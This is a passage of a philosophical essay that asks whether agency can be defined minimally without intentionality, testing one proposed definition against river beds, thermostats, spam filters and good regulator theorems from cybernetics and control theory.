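where τ is the stress from the water and τ_c is the threshold. If τ is below τ_c, no gravel moves. Suppose a flood has a stress of 0.20. If the threshold is 0.10, q is about 0.126. If earlier gentle flows have raised the threshold to 0.15, q is only about 0.045, so the same flood moves roughly a third as much gravel.

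Masteller and colleagues modelled the threshold as depending on past flow. When they fitted the model separately to each of the 23 years, it matched the data better than a constant threshold every time, with an average error of 0.015 instead of 0.025. But a flexible model should do well on data it has been fitted to, and when they used one set of parameters for all the years, it beat the constant threshold in only 12 of them. The model also ignores gravel brought in by landslides. Laboratory experiments do confirm, however, that past flow changes the threshold.

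The river bed therefore seems to satisfy the definition. It acquires information, because its packing depends on past flow. It sorts flows into those that strengthen it and those that weaken it, which gives a data model with two categories. The result affects its next interaction with the water. The physical requirements don't exclude it, because it has a vast number of grains that press against one another.

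*Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) reviews many other ordinary materials that keep a trace of their past and respond differently because of it. If we compress a crumpled plastic sheet under a weight, its height later varies repeatably under any lighter weight, but changes irreversibly once we exceed the earlier maximum. Even two gears can store one bit, because there is a small gap between their teeth. If we stop turning one gear and then start again, the other moves at once if the direction is the same and after a short delay if it is different.

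### Why almost any machine passes

The problem is general. Take a machine with update rule f and output rule g. Suppose that, for some state s, two inputs i and j lead to different outputs:

g(f(s, i)) ≠ g(f(s, j)).

Each state has only one output, so i and j must have led to different states. If the machine starts in s and the two inputs are equally likely, it acquires 1 bit of information, carried by its new state, about which one arrived.

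We can put two inputs in the same category if they lead from s to the same state. Every input then belongs to exactly one category, and i and j belong to different ones. The categories also have relations, such as "leads to a larger output than". Together, the categories and their relations are a data model in the minimal sense. The machine's output depends on the category of the input, so the model affects the machine's next interaction. If the outputs differ only after further inputs, the argument is the same except for the delay.

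So any machine whose inputs change its state, and whose state changes its output, satisfies all three clauses. The definition still excludes a doorstop with only one state and a clock that runs the same way whatever happens around it. It also excludes a system that has completely settled into thermal equilibrium because, as Keim and colleagues explain, reaching equilibrium erases the traces of the system's past.

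But most of the test cases meet the definition. The thermostat and the bacterium do, as one would hope, but so does the hot body, because sunshine makes it hotter and it then gives off more heat. The electron meets it if there is a suitable field around it, and even the doorstop does if we include its temperature in its state. The definition therefore technically passes the exclusion test, since it rules out some interacting systems, but it doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the river bed.

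Defenders can fairly reply that we sorted the inputs by their effects and the river bed did not. But this reply requires a sense of "organises" that Barzegar and colleagues don't give. They say that even a simple classification of incoming information is enough for a model, but they don't explain what classifying inputs requires beyond responding differently to them. The ordinary physical sense of "organises" doesn't help, because river channels also organise themselves. According to *Strain hardening by sediment transport* (2021), they adjust until the water's force rarely exceeds twice the threshold for moving gravel.

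### Stronger senses of "organises" and "uses"

The most detailed proposal for a stronger sense comes from Kagan and colleagues, who cite the 2023 definition among others and complain that such definitions start from what a system can do instead of how it does it. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and simply passes its input on, perhaps amplified or with added noise. A Class II system has memory, but a fixed rule governs how it transforms its input. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's activity:

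R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I is the input, R is the response, ε is noise, T is the rule that turns input into response, and G is the way that rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that every Class III system is one.

They illustrate the difference with simulated memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. When they drove one with a repeating voltage, a plot of current against voltage settled into a fixed loop, which is a sign of memory. They then added slow feedback that adjusted the component's sensitivity according to its recent activity, and the loop gradually shifted. The original memristor is in Class II and the modified one is in Class III.

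This would exclude many simple systems, but perhaps not the river bed. If we take the gravel formula as the rule T, its threshold changes over time. The weakening happens only when the water is strong enough to move gravel, so the bed's own response helps to change the rule. This puts the bed in Class III. But if we treat the threshold as part of the bed's state, and the equations for how it changes as a fixed rule, the bed is in Class II.

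Any Class III system can be redescribed in the same way, including the modified memristor. If we include T in the state, the larger system follows a fixed rule given by G. Abel and colleagues make a related point about adaptation. A policy of always responding to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts. Kagan and colleagues could reply that a rule should change more slowly than the responses it governs. That would make the distinction less arbitrary, but a river could also meet this requirement, because its bed can strengthen over a season, while a flood is over much sooner.

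In their scheme, a thermostat's class depends on how it is described. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, but the one they simulate switches on a fixed schedule regardless of its input. The two-state thermostat among the test cases is in Class II because it has a memory. They also list thermostats with feedback in that class.

There are several other candidates for what "organises" or "uses" could mean:

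- The parts of the system must constrain one another so closely that the whole is irreducible. Barzegar and colleagues endorse this for higher-level agents. In a loose sense, interlocking gravel already meets it, so it needs an exact measure.
- The system must select some data and discard the rest by a criterion of its own. The river bed keeps a trace of the water's force and none of its colour, so everything depends on what makes a criterion the system's own.
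- The system must read its record, and not just have one. *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design* (2024) describes how to store the answer to a yes-or-no question in a bucket of sand by turning a rod one way or the other. A friend recovers the answer by turning the rod again and watching how the sand resists. The friend reads the record and the sand doesn't. But the sand's resistance depends on the record whether or not anyone is watching, so reading must involve more than this.
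- The system must use its model to predict something. Briegel and the physicist James Hartle require versions of this, and Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, also require an agent to compare the consequences of different actions and reliably choose the best, which they argue no purely quantum system can do. The river bed predicts nothing in this sense.
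- The use must help to keep the system going, as Barandiaran and colleagues require. A bed that hardens does resist being washed away, so this condition also needs care.
- The model must be about the environment, so that it can be wrong. It is hard to say what a river bed would have to do to get a flood wrong.

Requiring prediction excludes the river bed most clearly, but it may also exclude the simple agents that the 2023 definition was meant to include. A process described as prediction can also be very simple. Laux and Cavalcanti built a second circuit that "guesses" the result of a later measurement from an earlier one. Its guesses should be right 75% of the time in theory, and were right 71.5% of the time on the real machine. But the experimenters worked out the best guess in advance, and the circuit only copies the first result into the qubit that holds the guess.

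### The spam filter

Barzegar and colleagues recognise that a system can behave as if it had a mental state without having one. Their example is a spam filter that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose half of all incoming email is spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 20% of spam but only 1% of other email. The probability that an email containing the word is spam is then

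(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

The filter computes this number, but it doesn't believe anything to degree 0.95. For this reason, Barzegar and colleagues deny that applying Bayes' rule makes the filter a Bayesian agent, which they describe as one that uses Bayesian probabilities in its dealings with the environment.

The filter may still be an agent. It takes in emails, sorts them into two categories, and uses the results to sort later ones, so it easily meets the minimal definition. It even seems to be at the third level of their scale, since it stores patterns from past emails and gives them weights. But they say an agent at that level can have objective Bayesian probabilities, which it assigns mainly on the basis of evidence. If the filter is at the third level, then, it should have them. If it isn't, that seems to be because it lacks degrees of belief, in which case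 the third level presupposes an intentional state after all.

This doesn't necessarily undermine the minimal definition, which doesn't mention belief. But it makes grading by level a less attractive solution to the electron problem, because the higher levels were supposed to develop from the lowest by adding complexity. The filter is much more complex than an electron, yet by their own account it still lacks something, and they leave open what that is. They also note that behaviour is our only evidence of whether a system uses Bayesian probabilities, even though using them differs from merely behaving consistently with them.

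Another of Laux and Cavalcanti's circuits widens the gap, because it doesn't do the calculation. It bets on whether a measurement will give 1. An earlier measurement shows whether the probability is 1/4 or 3/4, and the circuit stakes that amount for a payout of 1, so it breaks even on average. A circuit that always stakes 3/4 loses an average of 1/4 per bet, because it wins only half the time. The first circuit behaves like a gambler who knows the odds, but the experimenters calculated them and built the stakes into the gates.

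### Too weak or too strong?

Barzegar and colleagues expect some critics to find their definition too weak to capture what people mean by agency. Traditional accounts require intentional states, and even some recent scientific accounts require much more than theirs does. For instance, the simulated agents in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency* belong to a family of models in which an agent can try out the likely consequences of its actions internally before acting.

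They reply first that a naturalistic definition, which uses only terms that the natural sciences could accept, must leave out intentions, perception and mental states, at least at the start. They also reply that the higher levels can restore the features that critics find missing. Finally, they maintain that not every physical system satisfies the definition. This is correct, but the systems it excludes are mostly inert or unaffected by their surroundings, and critics who think the definition is too weak will want it to exclude the river bed as well.

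One could also object that the definition is too strong. Some people want every physical system to count as a quantum observer, and Barzegar and colleagues answer them with their criticism of Rovelli. A more interesting version of the objection comes from the embodied approach to cognition, which holds that skilled bodies deal with the world directly, without building an internal copy of it. If that is right, requiring a model could exclude many animals from being agents.

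Barzegar and colleagues reply that they are neutral about this dispute, and that the part of an agent that does the modelling could be its brain or its whole body. In either case, they say, it is a modelling element because of covariance, meaning that its activity varies with what happens in the environment. This answers the embodied approach, but it makes the charge of weakness much harder to resist. The packing of a river bed and the height of the water both vary with the river's flow, so both model the flow if covariance is enough for modelling. If it isn't enough, the definition still needs an account of what turns a trace of the environment into a model of it.

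## Whether a model must be about something

For river gravel to be a model of past floods, it must do more than bear traces of them. But if the packing of the gravel has to be about the floods, and get them right or wrong, the definition of agency now includes a property that philosophers usually associate with minds. The problem is a dilemma:

1. An agent must have a model of its environment.
2. Either a state is a model of the environment just because it covaries with it, or it must also represent the environment, correctly or incorrectly.
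3. If covariation is enough, almost everything has a model.
4. If a model must represent the environment, it is about the environment, so it has intentionality.
5. So a definition of agency in terms of models either covers almost everything or is not free of intentionality.

Premise 1 is part of the definition that Barzegar and colleagues propose. Premise 3 is hard to deny. Rovelli (2016) points out in *Meaning = Information + Evolution* that correlations are everywhere in nature. For example, the colour of the light from hot metal depends on the metal's temperature, and two particles on a rope can't be further apart than the rope is long.

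Premise 2 is more doubtful, because there may be something intermediate between covariation and representation. It is also unclear how serious a problem premise 4 is. A road map is about a region without being a mental state, but probably only because of the people who make and read it. A minimal definition needs states that are about something without depending on makers or readers.

### Similarity and shared structure

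The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains why the simplest account of representation, that a model represents whatever it resembles, fails. Similarity is normally symmetric, so if a portrait resembles its sitter, the sitter also resembles the portrait, but the sitter doesn't represent it. Any two things are also alike in some respect, so on this account everything would represent everything else.

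The account still fails if it counts only relevant similarities. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the trail isn't a picture of him, however good the likeness. The restricted account also can't allow for inaccurate models. If a model represents only what it resembles in the relevant respects, a bad likeness of something doesn't represent it at all.

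Shared structure is a more exact kind of similarity. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, which is also how Barzegar and colleagues define a data model. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their objects one to one so that the relations match. Isomorphism is symmetric too, and it is very easy to find. Let R be the relation "larger than" among three floods. Take any three pebbles, pair each flood a with a pebble φ(a), and define a relation on the pebbles:

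R′ = {(φ(a), φ(b)) : (a, b) is in R}.

The pebbles now have the same structure as the floods because we chose R′ to make them match. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, traces this kind of objection to Max Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928. Even if we insisted on a physical relation such as "heavier than", any three pebbles of different weights would still match the floods. Pebbles that didn't match would have a different structure, but they wouldn't be wrong about the floods.

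Weaker kinds of matching can run in only one direction, from the environment to the model. A homomorphism, for instance, lets many objects in the environment correspond to one in the model, as many temperatures correspond to a thermostat's Off state. But a weaker match is even easier to find, and it still doesn't allow the model to be wrong about the environment.

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, concludes that people often use similarity and isomorphism to represent things, but that representation does not consist in either. Suárez also expects a theory of representation to succeed only if it includes people's purposes and intentions. Ronald Giere included them by revising the similarity account. In his version, a scientist uses a model to represent something for some purpose by proposing that the two are alike in certain respects. The model then represents its target and not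 the reverse, and the proposal can be false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this account, the scientist's intentions alone make the model a representation.

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen go further. They hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does, and that all other representation derives from mental representation. If so, a definition of agency could not avoid appealing to minds by appealing to models instead. However, these theories mainly concern scientific models, which always have a user. A bacterium's internal states have no outside user, so if they represent anything, it must be for some other reason.

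### Inference and use

On inferential accounts, a model represents its target if it lets someone draw conclusions about the target. These accounts allow for error, because a conclusion can be false, but they require someone to draw the conclusion. When the size of past floods is inferred from a river bed, for example, a geologist makes the inference. If the agent itself must draw conclusions from its model, it already needs intentional states, because inference in the ordinary sense leads from some beliefs to others. If it is enough that an observer could draw them, any correlation counts as representation.

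Barzegar and colleagues worry that a model used only for inference might consist of propositions that fit together perfectly but have no connection with the world. Someone who only drew conclusions from it could check that they were coherent, but would be "trapped inside the model". They therefore require the conclusions to bear on future actions, and hold that action links the model to its target. The agent builds the model and uses it to deal with the environment, and this is supposed to explain why the model is about the environment and not the other way round.

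This explanation works only if use goes in only one direction, which it often doesn't in simple systems. A thermostat's state depends on the room's temperature and affects how that temperature changes next. But the room's temperature also depends on what the thermostat has done, and affects when the thermostat next switches. If the thermostat models the room because its state covaries with the room's temperature and it responds accordingly, then the room models the thermostat for the same reason.

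Use doesn't account for error either. Suppose a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor to 22 degrees while the rest of the room is at 17. The heater stays off, and we would say the thermostat has the temperature wrong. But its state still covaries with the temperature at the sensor, and it responds to that state as it always does. It is wrong only because it is supposed to track the room's temperature, and neither covariation nor use determines what it is supposed to track.

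Measuring the covariation doesn't help. The two ends of a compass needle, one of Rovelli's examples, share 1 bit of information even though they always point in opposite directions. A bacterium that always swims away from food has as much information about where the food is as one that always swims towards it. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on Rovelli's paper, observes that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a measure of information but never information itself.

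### Getting error from function

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that function provides the missing standard. Miłkowski quotes his 1986 definition. In simplified form, a device's being in state G means that an object is F if the device has the function of indicating the object's condition and does so partly by being in state G when the object is F.

Indication in Dretske's sense can't be false, because nothing indicates that an object is F unless the object is F. But a device can have a function and fail to perform it. When someone hallucinates, for example, part of the visual system is in a state that normally indicates a certain shape. No such shape is there, so the state indicates nothing, but it still has the function of indicating that shape, which is why it is false rather than meaningless.

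A thermostat gets its function from the people who designed it. Ruth Millikan and others argue that the states of organisms get their functions from natural selection. On their view, a state has the function of corresponding to something in the environment if earlier organisms survived and reproduced partly because they used this correspondence. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics.

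The theories differ in how much correspondence they require. Suppose a rabbit loses 1 unit of fitness whenever it runs and 100 if a fox catches it, and running always saves it. The rabbit should run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1%, so a very good alarm could be false almost 99 times out of 100. Such an alarm doesn't indicate foxes in Dretske's strict sense, and Miłkowski mentions this strictness as a possible weakness of the account. On Millikan's approach, the alarm can still be about foxes, because the occasions when there was a fox explain why rabbits have it.

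Rovelli's version depends on survival instead of history. Let P be the probability that an organism will die within a certain time, and P̃ the probability if we erase the correlation between one of its states and something outside it. The significance of the correlation is

M = P̃ − P.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on a bacterium's left or right, and the bacterium's risk of dying is 10% if it finds the food and 50% if it doesn't. If it always swims the right way, its risk of dying, P, is 0.1. Without the correlation between its direction and the food's location, it would find the food half the time, so P̃ is 0.3 and M, the difference, is 0.2. If it swims the right way nine times in ten, P is 0.14 and M is 0.16. If it always swims the wrong way, its direction still carries a full bit of information about where the food is, but M is −0.2.

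Unlike the amount of information, M distinguishes the first bacterium from the last. Rovelli's formal definition of meaningful information requires only that P and P̃ differ, so the last bacterium's information would also count as meaningful, but elsewhere he requires the risk to rise when we erase the correlation. Meaningful information can also be false. The state that sends the bacterium left means that food is on the left, so the one time in ten that the food is on the right, the information in that state is "not true".

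Although Rovelli's paper has evolution in its title, its formula doesn't refer to an organism's history. Natural selection explains why useful correlations are so common in organisms, but a bacterium that formed by chance yesterday could have them too. Under a theory that bases meaning on selection history, that bacterium's states would have no meaning, because it has no ancestors.

One problem with Rovelli's definition is that it doesn't require the organism to use the correlated state as a sign of anything. A hare's coat that turns white in winter correlates with snow, and if we erased this correlation, more hares would die. Under this definition, the white coat would therefore mean that there is snow, which would be false in a mild winter without snow. In the *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli calls information meaningful if it is useful and plays a key role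 in a cell's "aim-oriented behaviour". If we applied this condition to the hare, it would exclude the coat, because the coat hides the hare without guiding its behaviour.

Rovelli writes that "intentionality is built into the definition", since the information is always about something external. But he denies that the definition refers to anything mental. He presents it as the first link in a chain that leads eventually to human language and thought.

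### Hutto and Myin's objection

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that function and covariation are enough for content. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, and so has a condition under which it is correct. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they call explaining content in natural terms the Hard Problem of Content, and they argue that covariation alone can't solve it. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* illustrates their point with smoke, which indicates fire but doesn't represent that there is a fire.

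Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, argue that adding function isn't enough either. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. The frog's state could represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. The history of selection fits all three, because frogs that caught the one also caught the others. The choice matters because a frog that snaps at a pellet thrown by a scientist makes a mistake if its state means "food" but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Some philosophers accept all the descriptions together as the content. Hutto and Myin reply that even if we can assign content in a principled way, we don't need it to explain what the frog does.

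Hutto and Myin also object that "biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy". A heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning, but nothing about it is false. On their view, the frog's behaviour has a target and can miss it, but the frog doesn't represent the target as being any particular way. They call this directedness without content "Ur-intentionality". They trace content to social practices, such as those of language users who hold themselves to standards beyond their own.

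Miłkowski agrees that covariation isn't content, but thinks Dretske and others solved the problem in principle long ago by adding function. Mann and Pain similarly argue that Hutto and Myin overlook the difference between bare covariation and a mapping that function defines. This is a good reply to the comparison with the heart. A heart malfunctions by failing to pump, whereas a state whose function is to correspond to something malfunctions by failing to correspond to it, which is at least close to being false. Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard, because they accept that sentences have content even though nobody has a complete natural account of truth in language either.

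Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist who commented on Hutto and Myin's post, offers a harder case than the frog. A young songbird hears an adult's song, may then go months without singing, and gradually learns to produce the song by comparing its own attempts with what it remembers. If it goes deaf before it practises, it never learns the song. Thomson thinks we can't explain this without a stored representation. Myin answers that the adult's song changed the bird's brain, that the change corresponds to the song, and that calling the change a representation adds nothing.

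The example shows more than covariation, because the bird detects its own errors. But the bird corrects its singing to match its memory of the adult's song, and doesn't check the memory against the adult. The memory therefore works like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, not the detective's. If the young bird misheard the adult, practising wouldn't reveal the mistake. So the example is clearer evidence of an internal standard for behaviour than of an internal description of the world.

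A definition of agency may not have to settle this dispute, because on either view a frog that snaps at a pellet has gone wrong in a way that a river bed can't. Hutto and Myin use natural selection to explain what the frog's behaviour targets, while their opponents use it to explain what the frog represents.

### Being a model instead of having one

Some defenders of embodied cognition say that an organism is a model of its world rather than having one. On this view, its expectations are skills and a readiness to act in certain ways, not beliefs. Here too, Barzegar and colleagues reply that covariation used in later interaction is enough, whether it occurs in the brain or the whole body.

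Their definition, however, requires an agent to use its model. A brain state can affect what the rest of the organism does, but if the whole organism is the model, nothing is left to use it. "Using the model" then just means interacting with the environment. In this sense, the hare's coat is a model of the snow, and the hare uses it when the coat affects its later encounters with foxes.

The reply also conflicts with their reasons for rejecting similarity and isomorphism. They object that both relations are symmetric, whereas representation has a direction, but covariation is symmetric too. Use was supposed to supply the direction, but the example of the thermostat and the room shows that it may not.

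Hutto and Myin also warn against thinking of information as a commodity that a brain picks up, stores and processes. The three clauses of the 2023 definition seem to describe operations of this kind on some material inside the agent. If information is only covariation, gravel satisfies the clauses too, because they require only that a thing's states depend on its surroundings and its behaviour on its states.

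In *Neural representations not needed* (2014), Hutto and Myin argue that a notion of neural representation weak enough to do without content is either unfit for its purpose or vacuous. Barzegar and colleagues cite this paper as part of the move away from representational accounts of agency, but its argument is also a problem for their own "minimal notion of representation". Even if they don't need content, since they aren't explaining cognition, they need a notion of modelling that separates agents from other interacting systems, and covariation is too weak for that.

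### Is the definition circular?

Barzegar and colleagues define agents by their models, but they also hold that a model represents its target only because an agent uses it. Suppose we wrote both claims as definitions:

- An agent is a system that uses a representation of its environment.
- A representation of the environment is something that an agent uses to deal with it.

Combining them, we learn only that an agent is a system that uses what agents use. Barzegar and colleagues deny that their account is circular, on the grounds that agency is part of what models do but not part of the definition of a model. On this reading, a model is just a set of categories with relations between them. An agent is a system that forms such a model from its interactions and uses it in later ones. The model represents the environment only once the system uses it this way.

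Defining the terms in this order avoids circularity. But Barzegar and colleagues also say that modelling is "based on a minimal notion of representation". If that notion already involves use by an agent, the definition is circular again. To avoid this, they must mean something weaker, and covariation is the only candidate they offer.

If a model represents something only because an agent uses it, we must decide whether a system is an agent before we can say that it represents anything, so we can't use representation to exclude the river bed. Once the bed's packing counts as a data model and affects the next flood, the bed is an agent, and its packing represents past floods because an agent uses it. This answer to the charge of circularity therefore leaves Barzegar and colleagues with the covariation side of the dilemma.

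We could instead define agency and representation together, as we define buyers and sellers in terms of a sale. Both definitions would depend on what counts as use, so "use" would need a definition that doesn't mention agents and doesn't apply to gravel. We could define it by function, so that using a state means responding to it in a way that evolved because the state corresponded to something.

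### What "without intentionality" can mean

Barzegar and colleagues could mean several things by leaving intentionality out of their definition. If they mean that an agent needs no intentions, they are right, and the bacterium is a good example. It also seems possible to define agency without mental states. A biologist can find out what a bacterium's receptor evolved to track without asking whether the bacterium believes or wants anything. A definition that required states with such a function would therefore pass the independence test, even though those states would be about something. Premise 4 of the dilemma is true, but it is no objection to a definition that aims only to avoid intentional states.

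Whether agency can do without content is less certain. According to *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, most work on the subject treats intentionality and representation as equivalent. If they are equivalent, a functional definition reintroduces both. On Hutto and Myin's view, it reintroduces only directedness without content. The strongest claim is that an agent's model need not be directed at anything. This can be defended only if covariation is enough to make something a model, and by that standard the room is an agent that models its thermostat.

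If the definition relies on function, the bacterium still qualifies, but the river bed no longer does, because no process selected the packing of its gravel for corresponding to floods. The thermostat is an awkward case. Its state can be wrong about the room only because its designers intended it to track the room, so its agency would depend on someone else's intentional states. The definition is also no longer mainly about modelling, since function separates the bacterium from the river bed.

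## Whether every successful regulator has a model

We can use evolved function to distinguish the bacterium from the river bed only if we know something about their histories. Several theorems suggest a way to find models without that knowledge. They concern regulators, systems that keep something within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If every successful regulator has a model of what it regulates, we can infer the model from the success without first settling what the regulator's states are about. How much this helps depends on what "model" means in each theorem.

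### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the early study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who designs a good regulator must build a model. They also concluded that, to the extent that a brain succeeds in keeping its owner alive and does so efficiently, it must learn by forming models of its environment.

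In their set-up, the regulated system produces an event s, the regulator produces an event r, and together these determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose draughts change a room's temperature by s degrees, where s is −1, 0 or +1, and the regulator responds by adding r degrees. The total change is s + r, so a regulator that always sets r = −s keeps the temperature constant, and the outcomes have zero entropy.

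According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's events are a function of the system's events, r = h(s). Here, h(s) = −s. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping".

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same s with different actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then choose the action with the more common outcome more often, which would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. For example, if two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, their entropy is 0.97 bits, but at 70% and 30% it is 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses to s must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one of these responses and drop the others without changing the outcomes.

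This last step is why the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. A heating system with two identical boilers might choose at random which one to fire. It heats the house as well as a system that always fires the first boiler, but its actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these exceptions unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper doesn't establish what its title claims, and credit the point to earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. Baez found it hard to tell what the theorem was, and a comment on Wentworth's post quotes Baez offering "a guess about the essential core" of it.

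A more serious problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state s directly, so it has nothing to work out. A regulator that copied s would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function from s to the regulator's action can be constant. For example, a doorstop does the same thing however the wind blows and the door stays in place, so the doorstop is an optimal regulator and, by this standard, a model of the wind.

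Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. By this measure, a heater that jams and holds a room at exactly 45 degrees is optimal, because the temperature never varies. Conant and Ashby first define success more naturally, as reaching one of a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting a pheasant, but they replace this definition with entropy before the proof.

### When a regulator has to store a model

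Wentworth's first repair is to give the regulator only some data from which it could work out s. The simplest optimal regulator's action is still a function of s, so it behaves like a regulator that works out s and then responds to it. But behaving like such a regulator doesn't require working out s internally. If the data leave s uncertain, a similar result holds for a regulator that maximises expected utility, with the probabilities of the different values of s in place of s itself. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to outcomes that are partly random.)

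Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive its information in at least two parts, so that it has to keep some of the first until it acts. It must store no more information than it needs. The range of problems it could face, depending on the second part, must be wide enough.

Suppose a machine inspects the sky in the morning, and in the evening must accept or refuse a bet on whether it will rain overnight. It learns the odds of the bet only in the evening. If rain is 60% likely given one morning's sky and 70% likely given another's, the machine must store something different on the two mornings, because some bets are worth taking at 70% but not at 60%. If two different skies both make rain 60% likely, it should store the same thing, because the difference between them doesn't affect which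 bets are worth taking. What it stores therefore corresponds exactly to the probability of rain.

This is a much better sense of "model", but the argument relies on memory, economy and a variety of tasks, not on successful regulation alone. A thermostat has a single task, so the argument doesn't show that it must store a model of this kind.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle. Wonham, one of its originators, asserts that it holds for a very general class of regulators, both linear and nonlinear (Wonham, 2018).

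Suppose a pump keeps the water in a dock level while the tide outside goes through a fixed cycle. If the pump responds only to errors, it receives no signal once the level is right, so it must produce the correct sequence of pumping by itself. Its internal states must therefore cycle in step with the tide. Let ν map each state of the tide to a state of the pump. Moving the tide on by one step and then applying ν gives the same result as applying ν first and then moving the pump on by one step. In this sense, the pump behaves like a simplified copy of the tide.

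Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what a standard version of the principle assumes:

1. The environment runs by itself, unaffected by the regulator.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the regulator no longer depends on its input.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else.

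A thermostat in a draughty house violates the third assumption, because it has to keep reacting to stay within its range. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they prove only that the regulator models the whole settled system, including itself. In a discussion of the explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle*, one reader complains that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The reply accepts that this "sounds about right" and adds that the interesting claim is that working controllers satisfy the assumptions.

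### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues need none of these four assumptions. In their sense, a regulator has a model if an observer can read its states as beliefs that change correctly as new information arrives. The regulator no longer has to behave like a copy of its environment. Their work grew partly out of an attempt to understand the free energy principle.

They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. In state x, the agent performs the action g(x). The environment has a rule e, which takes its state y and the agent's action, and gives its next state y′ and a sensor reading i. The agent then moves to the state f(x, i). Together, they go from one pair of states to the next like this:

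(x, y) → (f(x, i), y′), where (y′, i) = e(y, g(x)).

The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. Because the pairs include the agent's own state, G can require a healthy body temperature as well as a comfortable room. A regulating set R is a nonempty subset of G that is closed, meaning that a pair in R always leads to a pair in R. If the system starts in R, it therefore stays in G forever. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists, so it doesn't have to succeed from every starting point.

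The interpretation uses two functions. The belief map ψ assigns to each state x of the agent the set ψ(x) of environment states that, according to the observer, the agent considers possible. If the set has one member, the agent is certain, and if it contains every state, the agent is completely ignorant. The normative map φ assigns to x the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goals.

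Beliefs have to change in a reasonable way. Suppose you know that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. You perform action a and get the reading i. The environment's new state must then be in the set

update(B, a, i) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, i) for some y in B}.

You may forget some of what you know and allow extra possibilities, but you mustn't rule out any of these. The belief map meets the consistency condition if, for every state x and reading i,

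update(ψ(x), g(x), i) ⊆ ψ(f(x, i)).

Virgo and colleagues call the agent a subjective good regulator if its belief map is consistent, if ψ(x) lies within φ(x) for every x, and if ψ(x) is not empty for at least one x. The second condition means that, whatever state the agent is in, it is meeting its goals if its beliefs are true.

Their theorem connects the two kinds of regulation. Let ψ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R, and let φ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G. The agent is then a good regulator, with R as its regulating set, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

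- R is not empty exactly when ψ(x) is not empty for some x.
- R lies within G exactly when ψ(x) lies within φ(x) for every x.
- R is closed exactly when ψ is consistent. If R is closed and y is in ψ(x), then after one step the environment's new state is in the set that ψ assigns to the agent's new state. Consistency requires the same thing for each possible sensor reading.

The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues think extending it to probabilistic systems is not straightforward.

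### A thermostat and a doorstop

Let the temperature of a room take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let 1 and 2 be the good values. A controller has two states, Heat and Cool. It raises the temperature by 1 in Heat and lowers it by 1 in Cool. It then senses whether the new temperature is at least 2. If so, its next state is Cool. Otherwise, it is Heat.

If the controller starts in Heat with the temperature at 1, the temperature rises to 2 and the controller switches to Cool. The temperature then falls to 1 and the controller switches back to Heat. The set {(Heat, 1), (Cool, 2)} is therefore closed, and both its temperatures are good, so it is a regulating set. It is the only one, because heating from 2 takes the temperature to 3 and cooling from 1 takes it to 0, neither of which is good.

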